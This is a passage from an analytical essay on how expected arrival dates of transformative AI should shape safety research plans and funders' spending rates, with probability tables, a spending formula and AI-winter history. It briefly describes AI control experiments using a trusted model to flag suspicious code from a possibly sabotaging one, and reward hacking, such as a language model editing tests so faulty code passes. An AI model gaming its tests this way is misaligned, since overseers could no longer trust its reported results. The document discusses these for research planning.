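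Work planned for an early arrival often remains useful if AI arrives late. Forethought points out that urgent technical projects train researchers who can move to other problems if the wait is long. Slow projects are generally less useful if AI arrives early, because an unfinished doctorate or treaty does little good. This asymmetry is the best part of the option-value argument, but it applies far more to research skills than to political trust or public support, which people do not acquire by working on urgent technical problems.

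Some work may be worth postponing until AI can help with it. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that AI will greatly increase the capacity for strategy research. Much of the research that people could add today may therefore be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it informs decisions made before then or improves the help AI gives. A think tank could reasonably postpone questions about the late stages of the transition, but not the work of getting ministers to trust its advice, which takes years of contact. The postponed research also might not get done. In February 2026, introducing an interview with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote that AI companies planned to redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but none had committed to a particular share of it.

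Option value therefore justifies delaying much of the research, but it is a poor reason for everyone to delay building fields, movements and institutions.

### Forethought's estimate

In January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor compared three dates for automated AI R&D, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research and development. Transformative AI could follow somewhat later.

- **By the end of 2027:** one of the current leading US companies very probably gets there first. Progress afterwards is fast, because better software drives most of it. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI, no binding international agreement exists, and safety donors have more money than they can spend well in time.
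- **By the end of 2035:** the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Current companies may have lost their lead, possibly after a short AI winter. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at the 2026 level or better.
- **By the end of 2045:** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower, so people may have a long period in which they can use human-level AI labour to prepare for stronger systems.

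The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what happens afterwards. Reducing the risk by one percentage point achieves less if a dictator then seizes the world than if a good society survives. Forethought treats the value of preventing a takeover as the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. Each author estimated that expected value by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that everything in the rows above has gone well.

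| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
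| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of compromise between value systems | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Published value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor reached her 2027 figure in the first row by adding the risks from China and the United States. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage (so much power that nobody else can resist) and puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if that happens. For the United States, the figures are 85% and 22%. The combined risk is about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration. She thinks a US coup is much less likely by 2045, but she raises China's chance of dominance to 50%, which cancels the gain. This is why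 neither author's figures improve steadily with time.

MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he suspects that very few people have values that would lead to a near-best future. This pessimism lowers his totals for all three dates, so it hardly affects the choice between them, which depends only on the ratios. Both authors rate 2035 highest, Taylor by 29% over 2027 and MacAskill by 54%. Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, but 2045 still comes last in her ranking.

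Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the two least certain rows. If only the rows on power and other catastrophes are counted, 2035 beats 2027 by about 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her figures for the other two rows illegible guesses, and MacAskill has particularly little confidence in his figures for reflection and compromise. If Taylor's guesses for those two rows were five percentage points higher for 2027 and five lower for 2035, 2027 would score higher, at 0.25 to 0.23.

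The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the early date first. They had expected later arrival to mean a better future, but became much less sure once they considered China's growing influence. They present their numbers as a less important result than the need to consider the value of the future at all.

The row on other catastrophes changes little between dates, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* gives some support for that. Its guess is that each extra year of alignment research would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. It puts the extra risk from natural disasters such as asteroids and volcanoes at about 0.0001% a year, so only new technologies such as engineered pathogens could plausibly make waiting as dangerous as hurrying. The paper compares arrival dates by how safe they would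 be for humanity. That doesn't settle which date a person choosing a project should plan for, because extra work may hardly be needed if AI arrives at the safest date.

### Who should plan for which date?

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if automated AI R&D arrives in 2027, or by 1 point if it arrives in 2035. Using Taylor's numbers, planning for 2027 scores 1.5 × 0.21 = 0.315 and planning for 2035 scores 1 × 0.27 = 0.27. The researcher should plan for 2027 if the two dates are equally likely, but switch to 2035 if 2027 is less than about 86% as likely (0.27 ÷ 0.315). Using MacAskill's numbers, planning for 2035 scores very slightly higher even if the dates are equally likely, by 0.068 to 0.066.

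Forethought recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once focus on early arrival dates, because it thinks they may well achieve the extra reduction in risk needed to justify that focus. If transformative AI arrives soon, the field will lack skilled people more than money.

Funders should plan for an arrival date closer to 2035. Nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, because organisations need time to hire and train staff. If transformative AI arrives later and the last stretch of progress towards it is slower, donors may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control.

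Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future beyond survival, for example by preventing AI-enabled coups or improving public debate, plan for dates around 2045. This work is wasted if AI takes over, so its value is the improvement people make multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance were 70% for an early arrival and 85% for a late one, the same improvement would be worth about a fifth more at the later date. MacAskill and Taylor do not know whether people could make a larger or smaller improvement by the later date, which makes this their weakest recommendation.

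The advice for direct workers has also become dated since January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By December 2026 it was only about a year away. The AI Futures Project had raised its probability of arrival in 2027 in its November forecast, but an 18-month project started in December would finish too late to help if AI arrived that year. Researchers who want to act on the new forecast need projects that can produce results within months.

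### Ord's portfolio

Ord argues that a community should spread its work across possible arrival dates, as an investor spreads money across a portfolio. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview recorded in July, explains that individuals can specialise as long as somebody prepares for each plausible period. Someone well placed to influence an AI company today should keep trying to do so, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution or rise in government over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first.

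Diminishing returns are one reason for this. Suppose the chance of success at each date rises with the logarithm of the effort spent on it, and that work for one date does nothing for another. The community then does best by dividing its effort in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by the value of success at that date. If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, Taylor's values imply 44% of effort for 2027 and 56% for 2035. If 2027 becomes half as likely as 2035, the shares become 28% and 72%. One researcher may have to switch completely after such a change, but about five-sixths of the community can carry on as before.

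Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society prepare too little for early arrival. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on it, though he says he does not know the full range of their projects. Someone who thinks automated AI R&D has an even chance of arriving within five years could accept his whole argument and still advise most people, but not everyone, to plan for early dates.

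A project that takes five years might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI arrives first, according to 80,000 Hours. That could be enough to favour an alternative that is almost as good, but not one that would do only a tenth as much good. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. He thinks people reject such projects too often because they fear feeling foolish if AI makes years of effort obsolete. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought the same fear was discouraging work on the possibility that AI would arrive early, since researchers did not want to spend 20 years preparing for something that would probably not happen.

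### How the world may differ by 2035

Work for a late date also has to suit the world in which AI arrives. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord imagines how much could change by 2035, when the United States will be in the third presidential term counting from the current one:

- AI may use quite different core technology. Nine years before he wrote, large language models did not exist.
- Other companies may lead, perhaps because a bubble has burst and ruined those that expanded too fast.
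- US export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. China may also have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips.
- Unemployment may have passed 10% because of AI, and voters may support rules that look impossible today.
- People who warned about AI may have lost their credibility because the predicted upheaval did not come.

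Ord presents these as possibilities and does not say how likely each one is. Several would have opposite effects on the same project. High unemployment might make a government eager to regulate AI, while a Chinese lead might make the same government unwilling to slow down. A detailed plan for 2035 would probably be wrong about at least one of them, which is a reason to build things that are useful in many circumstances, such as savings, broad expertise and a good reputation.

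Ord advises people who take late dates seriously to be more open to ideas that could not work today and to put less effort into plans that depend on current companies or politicians. They should spend less time following daily AI news and be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now. They should also avoid claims that would discredit them if transformative AI arrives late. A campaigner who says publicly that it will arrive in 2027 may get more attention that year, but will find it harder to get people to listen in 2035 if it still hasn't arrived. Saying that it could arrive in 2027 but might take until 2040 gives people the same reason to prepare now, and the campaigner can repeat the warning later.

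## How would research plans change?

AI safety researchers who expect a longer wait should spend less time on findings about particular models and more on methods that will work on their successors. They can also start some theoretical work that will take ten years to produce results. The field should not move everyone to this slower work, because a later median forecast still leaves a real chance of early arrival. AI research assistants complicate the choice because they may become good as soon as previously expected, even if transformative AI is late, and they would then speed up some kinds of slow research.

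### Which safety research keeps its value?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides safety research into four areas: assessing a system's risks before release, developing systems that meet a specification, controlling them after release, and preparing society for incidents. Each area contains both short-lived and lasting work. In risk assessment, for example, the results of testing one company's chatbot lose most of their value when the company replaces the model, but rules for testing any chatbot can still be used.

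#### Work tied to current models and companies

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and many of their findings concern a single model. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of patterns of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet, called "features", that correspond to concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic has since retired that model, so few people need the list of its features, but researchers can apply the same method to newer language models.

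AI control is the study of how to get useful work safely from an AI system that may be trying to cause harm. In an early experiment, published in 2023, the non-profit Redwood Research treated GPT-4 as the possible saboteur. GPT-3.5, a weaker but trusted model, rated how suspicious each piece of GPT-4's code looked so that people could check the most suspicious pieces. The detection rates apply only to those two models. The procedure should stay useful for longer, but it requires a trusted model that is not much less capable than the suspect one, and such a model might not exist for a new kind of AI.

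The findings of METR's October 2026 investigation of Anthropic depend on the company as well as its models, so METR would have to repeat the investigation within a year or two even if the technology stayed the same. The findings would be of little use if another company led the field in 2037.

#### Work that carries over to other kinds of AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei (then at Google) and five co-authors published in 2016, has stayed relevant longer than the technology it was written for. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces later work on alignment, control and interpretability to the 2016 paper's five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing the task. Another is scalable oversight, which means supervising a system when people can check only a small part of its work. The others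 are harmful side effects, safe exploration, and coping with conditions that differ from those in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described a cleaning robot that earns its reward by switching off its cameras so that it sees no mess. Ten years later, a language model does much the same thing when it edits tests so that its faulty code passes. The problem has lasted because it can arise whenever people train a system on an imperfect measure of success. The proposed remedies have lasted less well because many were designed for robots or game-playing programs that learn by trial and error.

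Evaluation standards and monitoring systems can also outlast particular models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends both as useful across many scenarios, especially if countries coordinate them. A standard might require, for example, that outside testers can use a model without its safety filters, which makes sense for almost any design. According to the paper, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders forecast. A delay therefore allows more of these standards and systems to be finished, and they stay useful afterwards.

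#### Slow foundational work

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how systems that reason and pursue goals would behave, whatever their design. It includes decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. One of its main results, logical induction (2016), shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Such theorems remain true when companies release new models, but they may never apply to any system people build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which started much of this work, stopped supporting its agent foundations team in 2024, having concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

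The Alignment Research Center is trying to define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour. With a good definition, software might be able to estimate, without trying every possible input, how often a network would do something dangerous. This work would remain useful through many changes of model, but probably not if another technology replaced neural networks.

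#### The cause of the delay

How quickly research becomes outdated depends on why transformative AI is late. If investors withdraw, companies may keep using today's designs for years, and interpretability findings would stay useful for longer than usual. If current methods stop improving, researchers will look for new ones, and work on language models could become obsolete well before 2037. If the delay comes from slow adoption, safety researchers have little reason to change their plans. A research group therefore needs to know why its forecast changed before it reassigns staff.

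### Can AI finish what people start?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) argues that early arrival harms slow research less than people think, because AI can continue an agenda that people have left unfinished. AI systems that do research will need directions, and people can give better ones if they have already worked out a subject's concepts and open problems. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov concludes that, even if late arrival is unlikely, it is reasonable to work on theory that people alone could not put to use for decades, such as agent foundations.

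The main question is how much an unfinished research agenda is worth. In a comment on the post, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. Suppose a theory project does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives late, while a control project does 4 units if it arrives early and 1 if it arrives late. The table shows how likely early arrival must be for the control project to be the better choice.

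| Value of the unfinished theory if AI arrives early | Choose control if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A tenth of its full value (1 unit) | 75% |
| Half its full value (5 units) | Never |

Charbel-Raphaël guessed that Nesov is right in principle but that his argument would change few decisions. He added that a flawed agenda could lead AI researchers to entrench bad ideas, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing their work will still matter.

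Someone also has to give the agenda to an AI system, and commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagreed about who that would be. Nikola Jurkovic thought it would be the leaders of AI companies, and that theorists should therefore put more effort into becoming credible to them. The user johnswentworth replied that several companies sell access to models close to the best available, so outside researchers can use those. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies have far more compute and would devote more of it to their own research once automation proved worthwhile, and Thane Ruthenis said they might stop selling their strongest models. By late 2026 Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models, which gives Ruthenis's worry some support.

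If capable research assistants arrive on time but transformative AI does not, Nesov's argument becomes stronger in one respect. *Sentient welfare across three futures* points out that early arrival might leave researchers with little calendar time but a great deal of AI research time. A delay would give them plenty of both. A theorist could give the assistants one problem, check the answer and correct the agenda before moving to the next, so a flawed agenda would do less damage. Theorists outside the companies would also have more time to get access to the assistants. But people would no longer need to rush out rough agendas before a deadline, and could concentrate on choosing good problems and checking results.

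However, assistants may be able to take over experiments before theory. In the middle case of a 2026 note, the researcher David Demitri Africa expected that by mid-2027 AI would handle open-ended machine-learning experiments of about a week, but not a full research cycle. The length of tasks AI could handle would reach about two and a half days by April 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and 15 to 18 days if it doubled every 90 days. AI systems were already producing new mathematical proofs in November 2026, but the hardest part of agent foundations is often finding the right definition, and proof checkers can't be used to test whether a definition captures what people care about.

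Jurkovic concluded that researchers should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap, and this also applies here. A group that expects good AI assistants in 2028 and transformative AI in 2037 might wait a year to build a large test environment, but it would have little reason to delay deciding what to test.

### Which questions must people settle first?

Supporters of leaving much AI strategy research to future AI would still do some of it now. They would first work on questions that affect decisions made between now and shortly after the world's capacity for strategy research has grown a hundredfold. They guess this period will last about five years, though it could last anywhere from 1.5 to 15. These questions include how dangerous AI could be before it greatly exceeds human ability, which checks on political power will fail once AI does the work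 of officials, and which early choices would be hard to reverse. They would leave questions such as how to divide up the resources of space until later, apart from a little work now in case AI does not help as expected.

Critics accept that some questions can wait for AI, but they would discount the value of working on those questions now instead of ruling it out. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question as people could do now, work on it today loses about half its expected value. If the chance is 90%, it loses about 90%. The best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a 50% discount will often leave a researcher's choice unchanged. If returns to research are logarithmic, the field as a whole should give such questions 50% as much effort in the first case, and 10% in the second, as equally important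 questions that AI will not answer in time.

The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can be more than 90% confident that a question can wait. Supporters of waiting compare themselves to people before the industrial revolution, who could safely have predicted that humanity would do far more thinking about space before it reached the moon. Critics reply that AI may become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy, that outsiders may not have access to it, and that a question may become urgent earlier than expected. Any one of these would spoil the plan to wait, so confidence above 90% seems justified for only a few questions.

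If AI research assistants arrived years before transformative AI, much of the uncertainty about leaving analysis to AI would disappear. Doing so would be safer than it looks today, because AI would have more time to analyse a question before anyone had to act on the answer, and people could see which kinds of question it handled badly. But groups that had postponed a question until AI could help would then have to take it up, even though assistants would be better still the following year.

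Analysis also can't replace preparations that take calendar time, such as building systems that detect engineered diseases. And people need to learn to recognise a good answer, which is easier if they have tried to answer some of the questions themselves. With assistants available and transformative AI still years away, much of the time people saved on research would be best spent on these two tasks.

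### What happened to research during the AI winters?

#### After the Lighthill report

In the 1960s, Britain's Science Research Council gave a sizeable grant to help set up an AI department at Edinburgh University. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council worried that British AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician who had not worked on AI, for a report. In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar shows that the council gave the supposedly independent report a preliminary steer. He also traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

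Lighthill's report, published in early 1973, supported AI research related to automation but harshly criticized robotics. Britain then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. When the government returned to the field on a large scale in 1983, through its Alvey programme, it called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Lighthill report also led the US Department of Defense to set up a panel on the AI programme of its research agency, DARPA. DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a direct military use. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey. The report was only part of the cause, since a 1969 law had already restricted the military to research with an obvious military purpose.

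Speech research suffered as well. DARPA had committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 to systems that could understand continuous speech. One of them, HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance exactly how to test it. DARPA dropped the planned five-year follow-on. Sceptical funders can easily read an ambiguous result as a failure, so a safety group that fears a long wait should agree on its tests early.

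#### After the fall of the Lisp machine market

Funding returned in 1983, when DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its new Strategic Computing Program. Federal funding for AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Private investors backed companies that sold expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, and Lisp machines, the expensive computers that ran many of these systems. Cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems then destroyed the market for Lisp machines. Symbolics, the leading maker, lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 financial year.

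Basic research was cut first. Total federal spending on AI rose in 1988, but DARPA's funding for basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year. Applied work did better. A single DARPA programme on intelligent systems and software received roughly $60 million in 1995.

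Many researchers and companies kept going by renaming their work or changing its purpose. Some users began to call expert systems "knowledge-based systems", a name that described the technology without implying expertise. Developers built AI methods into larger products that they did not sell as AI. US patents in AI, expert systems and neural networks rose from fewer than 20 in 1988 to more than 120 in 1996, although looser patent rules for algorithms explain some of the increase.

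James and Janet Baker kept working on speech recognition by changing employers. They finished doctorates on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University in 1975, joined IBM when few other organisations worked on the problem, moved to a subsidiary of Exxon in 1979, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company survived on custom projects, government contracts and simpler products that required users to pause between words. In 1997, more than 20 years after the Bakers finished their doctorates, it launched a general dictation program that could follow continuous speech. Their method used statistics on which sounds and words follow one another, while most of their rivals tried to program in rules of English and knowledge about the speaker.

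Safety researchers could adapt in similar ways. An interpretability team that lost its grants might find customers who need to know why a medical system makes mistakes. But its customers could gradually come to decide what the team studied, as the military did after 1973. Agent foundations research would be much harder to sell, so it would depend more on funders willing to wait for results.

#### Patient support for neural networks

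The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) is the usual example of such a funder. It launched its first programme, on AI and robotics, in 1983. Geoffrey Hinton joined in 1987, when most computer scientists were sceptical of his work on neural networks, and has said he came to Canada partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its early members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton. A summer school that began with 28 students in 2005 now has more than 2,700 alumni.

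CIFAR spent little by the standards of AI research. Mel Silverman, who recommended new programmes for the institute, recalled persuading it to give the 2004 group about $10 million over ten years. DARPA had committed a hundred times as much to Strategic Computing. CIFAR could also be patient because it reviewed the programme only every few years. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, so the first came four years before neural networks beat other methods at image recognition and won over most of the field.

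People tell this story because it ended well, and much of the account comes from CIFAR itself. The breakthrough also needed fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled images, which others had paid for. Long-term funding has often failed to produce the hoped-for results. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in 1984 to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. It had backers for decades but did not produce the general intelligence he hoped for. In 1990 a funder could not easily have told whether neural networks or Cyc would succeed. CIFAR's example therefore supports small, long grants to several unfashionable approaches more than a large bet on one.

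### Illustration: a research group of ten

Suppose a safety group with ten researchers moves its median forecast for transformative AI from 2029 to 2037 in January 2027, because current methods are improving more slowly than it expected. Its income stays the same. All the numbers here are invented.

The group should still plan for the possibility that AI arrives early. Toby Ord, whose median estimate is 2038, wrote for Forethought that he still sees about a one-in-five chance of arrival within the next five years. The group adopts a similar figure but keeps slightly more than a fifth of its staff on urgent work, because fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives early, so each of them can make more difference.

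| Work | Researchers before | Researchers after |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and safety tests of one company's current model | 4 | 1 |
| AI control | 3 | 2 |
| Reward hacking and scalable oversight, tested on several kinds of model | 2 | 3 |
| Evaluation standards and ways to check AI-produced research | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 2 |

Three of the four people who study the company's current model finish their experiments by March, publish their data and code, and do not repeat the work on the next release. The group also cancels a large software test environment that would have taken two engineers a year to build. It will reconsider the project in 2028, when AI assistants may be able to build most of it.

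One researcher continues to test the company's new models, mainly so that the group keeps its access and contacts there. Two others stay on AI control, but they now run each experiment on models from at least two companies and record which results hold across them. If transformative AI becomes likely to arrive early again, these three can train their colleagues.

Two researchers in a group begin a theory project that they expect to take six years. Every six months they write down their definitions, open problems and failed attempts so that a new colleague or an AI system could continue the work. Two others draft evaluation standards and give AI assistants 20 research problems each quarter, including some that the group has already solved but not published. They record how often the answers are right and how long they take to check. The group can then use its own results to decide which work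 to hand over to AI.

The group also writes down what would make it switch back. Any two of these signs would be enough:

- Assistants complete at least half of the quarterly problems from question to written result, and checking takes less than a tenth of the time the work would have taken people.
- Independent investigators with inside access find that progress at two leading companies is at least three times as fast as in the past. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice as fast.
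- A leading company lets AI systems choose and run most of its research projects without human approval.
- The group's own estimate of the chance of arrival within three years rises above 40%.

The group checks the list of signs every quarter, and if two appear, it moves four people back to control and testing within a month. Neither a record on a single benchmark nor a recovery in AI share prices would count as a sign.

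Being able to switch back matters because the new forecast may be wrong. The group has moved four people away from urgent work. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029 and the group never moves them back, it will have done 12 fewer person-years of that work. If the signs appear at the end of 2027 and the group moves them back at once, it will lose only about four person-years, plus the few weeks the researchers need to catch up with the latest models.

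## How fast should funders spend if they expect a longer wait?

A funder that expects a longer wait for transformative AI should usually give away a smaller share of its money each year, because the money has to last longer. In the simplest model, if the yearly chance of arrival falls from 20% to 5%, the best yearly spending rate falls from 22% of the fund to 7%. The change is much smaller if money will still be useful after arrival. Donors and their advisers argued in 2026 about whether it will be. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks large donors should keep most of their money for the period of fastest AI progress. His critics want them to give away 30–50% of it by the end of 2029.

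### A simple spending rule

Suppose a donor's money does good only until transformative AI arrives, and each year's benefit grows with the logarithm of that year's spending, so every doubling helps equally. The donor invests the rest of the fund at a yearly return r. Saving is risky because transformative AI may arrive before the money is spent. The hazard rate, h, is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The discount rate, δ, covers other reasons to value later benefits less, such as the risk of a different catastrophe.

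With logarithmic benefits, an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1 ÷ spending. If the donor saves that dollar for a year, it grows to 1 + r dollars, but the donor must multiply its benefit by (1 − δ) and by (1 − h). In the best plan, the donor cannot gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next, so:

1 ÷ spending this year = (1 + r)(1 − δ)(1 − h) ÷ spending next year

Next year's spending is therefore (1 + r)(1 − δ)(1 − h) times this year's. Now suppose the donor gives away the same share of the fund, s, every year. What remains earns the return, so a year later both the fund and the spending are (1 + r)(1 − s) times as large. Setting the two growth factors equal removes r:

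1 − s = (1 − δ)(1 − h), so s ≈ δ + h

The best spending rate is the discount rate plus the hazard rate. With a 2% discount rate, a fund should spend 22% a year if the hazard rate is 20%, and 7% a year if it is 5%. A $1 billion fund earning 7% a year would give away $220 million in its first year at the higher spending rate and $70 million at the lower one. After ten years without transformative AI, it would have about $164 million left at the higher rate and $952 million at the lower one.

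The return drops out because its two effects cancel. A higher return rewards saving, but it also makes the donor richer, so the donor can afford to give more now. The effects cancel only if benefits are logarithmic. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, they would diminish more slowly as grants got larger, and a donor facing a 20% hazard and earning 7% would spend more than a third of the fund each year. At a 5% hazard, the best rate would still be about 7%.

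The rule also assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard changes, the best rate is one divided by the expected number of years until arrival, with later years discounted. A constant 22% corresponds to about four and a half years. Toby Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and a very long tail. Filling in the gaps between his published figures gives an expected wait of about 18 discounted years, and so a spending rate of roughly 6%.

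Under Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution from before November 2026, the best spending rate for the middle of that year is about 13%, assuming that after 2037 transformative AI has a 5–6% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. If January 2029 came without transformative AI, his median would move about three years later, but the best spending rate would still be about 12%. A funder whose timeline lengthens only because time has passed therefore has little reason to spend a smaller share of their remaining money, while one who learns that AI progress is slower than expected has much more reason to do so.

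### Grants whose effects last

In the simple rule, a grant helps only in the year the donor makes it, but a trained researcher or a good relationship with a regulator can still be useful years later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model in which spending adds to two lasting stocks, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is how much control the funder and its allies have over how AGI develops, through personal contacts or policy.

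The model treats all funders as one, with about $4 billion to spend on AI risk. In words, its main equations are:

- change in capital = growth of capital − spending on research − spending on influence
- change in research = research that the new spending buys − research that becomes outdated
- change in influence = influence that the new spending buys − influence that fades
- preparedness = a weighted combination of research and influence
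- chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year = an S-shaped function of preparedness in that year

Doubling a year's spending buys less than twice as much research or influence, and influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-curve, so extra preparation helps most on the steep middle part. To value a spending plan, the model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, discounts later years and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the plan with the highest total.

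The table shows the best average spending rates for 2022–2030. For the hard cases with later medians, Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places, so the table shows a range. The last row applies the simple rule to a constant hazard with the same median and a 2% discount rate.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
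| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |
| Simple rule | 10% | 6% | 4% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

Their rates are mostly higher than those of the simple rule. One reason is that research funded early can help whenever AGI arrives, while a grant under the simple rule must do its good at once. Another is that influence is cheaper before competitors arrive. They also assumed that the capital for AI risk was growing 20% a year and that this growth would slow to 8.5% over ten years. If capital grows more slowly, the best spending rate is lower. The assumption soon looked optimistic, since one of the large funders they named, the FTX Foundation, lost its source of money when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks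 later.

A longer wait lowers the best spending rate most if making AI safe is hard. When the median AGI date moves from 2030 to 2040, the best rate falls by about four-fifths in the hard case, but only by just over a quarter, from 25% to 18%, in the easy case. If the problem is hard and AGI is near, the funder has to try to reach the steep part of the S-curve straight away. With ten more years, it can let its money grow first. If the problem is easy, the funder is already on the steep part and gains less by waiting. A funder that lengthens its timeline should therefore consider how hard it thinks the problem is.

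These medians were 8, 18 and 28 years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote. Ord's 2038 is about 12 years away at the end of 2026, so it would fall between the first two columns. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are earlier than anything in the table. The rates don't apply directly today because the amount of money, the number of researchers and the competition for influence have all changed since 2022.

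The model also includes a possible "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows AGI is about to arrive and can spend what it has left. If the funder can spend 10% of its money in the last six months, its expected success rises by 36% compared with no warning. If it can spend 20% over the last year, the increase is 56%. A warning also makes it better to spend faster beforehand. These results support keeping a reserve for the end, but a much smaller one than MacAskill has in mind.

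Cook and Corlouer say their model handles research by outsiders poorly, and that this matters most for people with long timelines. During a long delay, companies and governments might do much of the safety work that a donor would otherwise fund. The model also assumes diminishing returns stay constant over time, although AI assistants could let the same money buy much more research in 2035 than it did in 2022.

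### The value of an accurate date

Large errors in timelines matter for spending. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to compare funders with median timelines of 2027 and 2039. In the medium-difficulty case, if a funder was nearly certain of the shorter timeline and then learned that the longer one was right, it could raise its expected success by 20% (for example, from 30% to 36%) by changing its spending. Correcting the opposite mistake gained 40%, or 35% according to a caption in the same article.

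Changes of less than ten percentage points in a funder's belief in either timeline made almost no difference. In Cook's figures, lowering the probability of the short timeline from 50% to 25% moves the combined median from 2030 to 2033, so a ten-point change moves it by about a year. By that standard, Kokotajlo's year-and-a-half revision in April 2026 would barely justify changing a budget.

It is less clear which mistake is worse. Cook reports larger gains for people who had wrongly expected a long wait, but his analysis of the full results finds the largest gains for people who were wrongly confident of a short one. The simple rule also suggests that wrongly expecting a short wait is worse. A donor who spends 22% a year when 7% would be right, and never corrects the mistake, does as badly as one who spends at the right rate but starts with 63% less money. Spending 7% when 22% would be right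 is like starting with 37% less.

The hasty donor does so badly under the simple rule because earlier grants no longer help once the fund has nearly run out. Spending too fast wastes less if grants have lasting effects. The simple rule better describes grants for safety tests on current models, because the results soon become outdated. A donor who pays to train researchers has less to lose by giving early, since Cook's model better describes those grants.

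Cook also thought that funders in 2022 were spending too slowly even for someone whose median forecast was 2039. So a funder spending far below the best rate for a short timeline could still need to spend more after lengthening its timeline.

### What if money stays useful after arrival?

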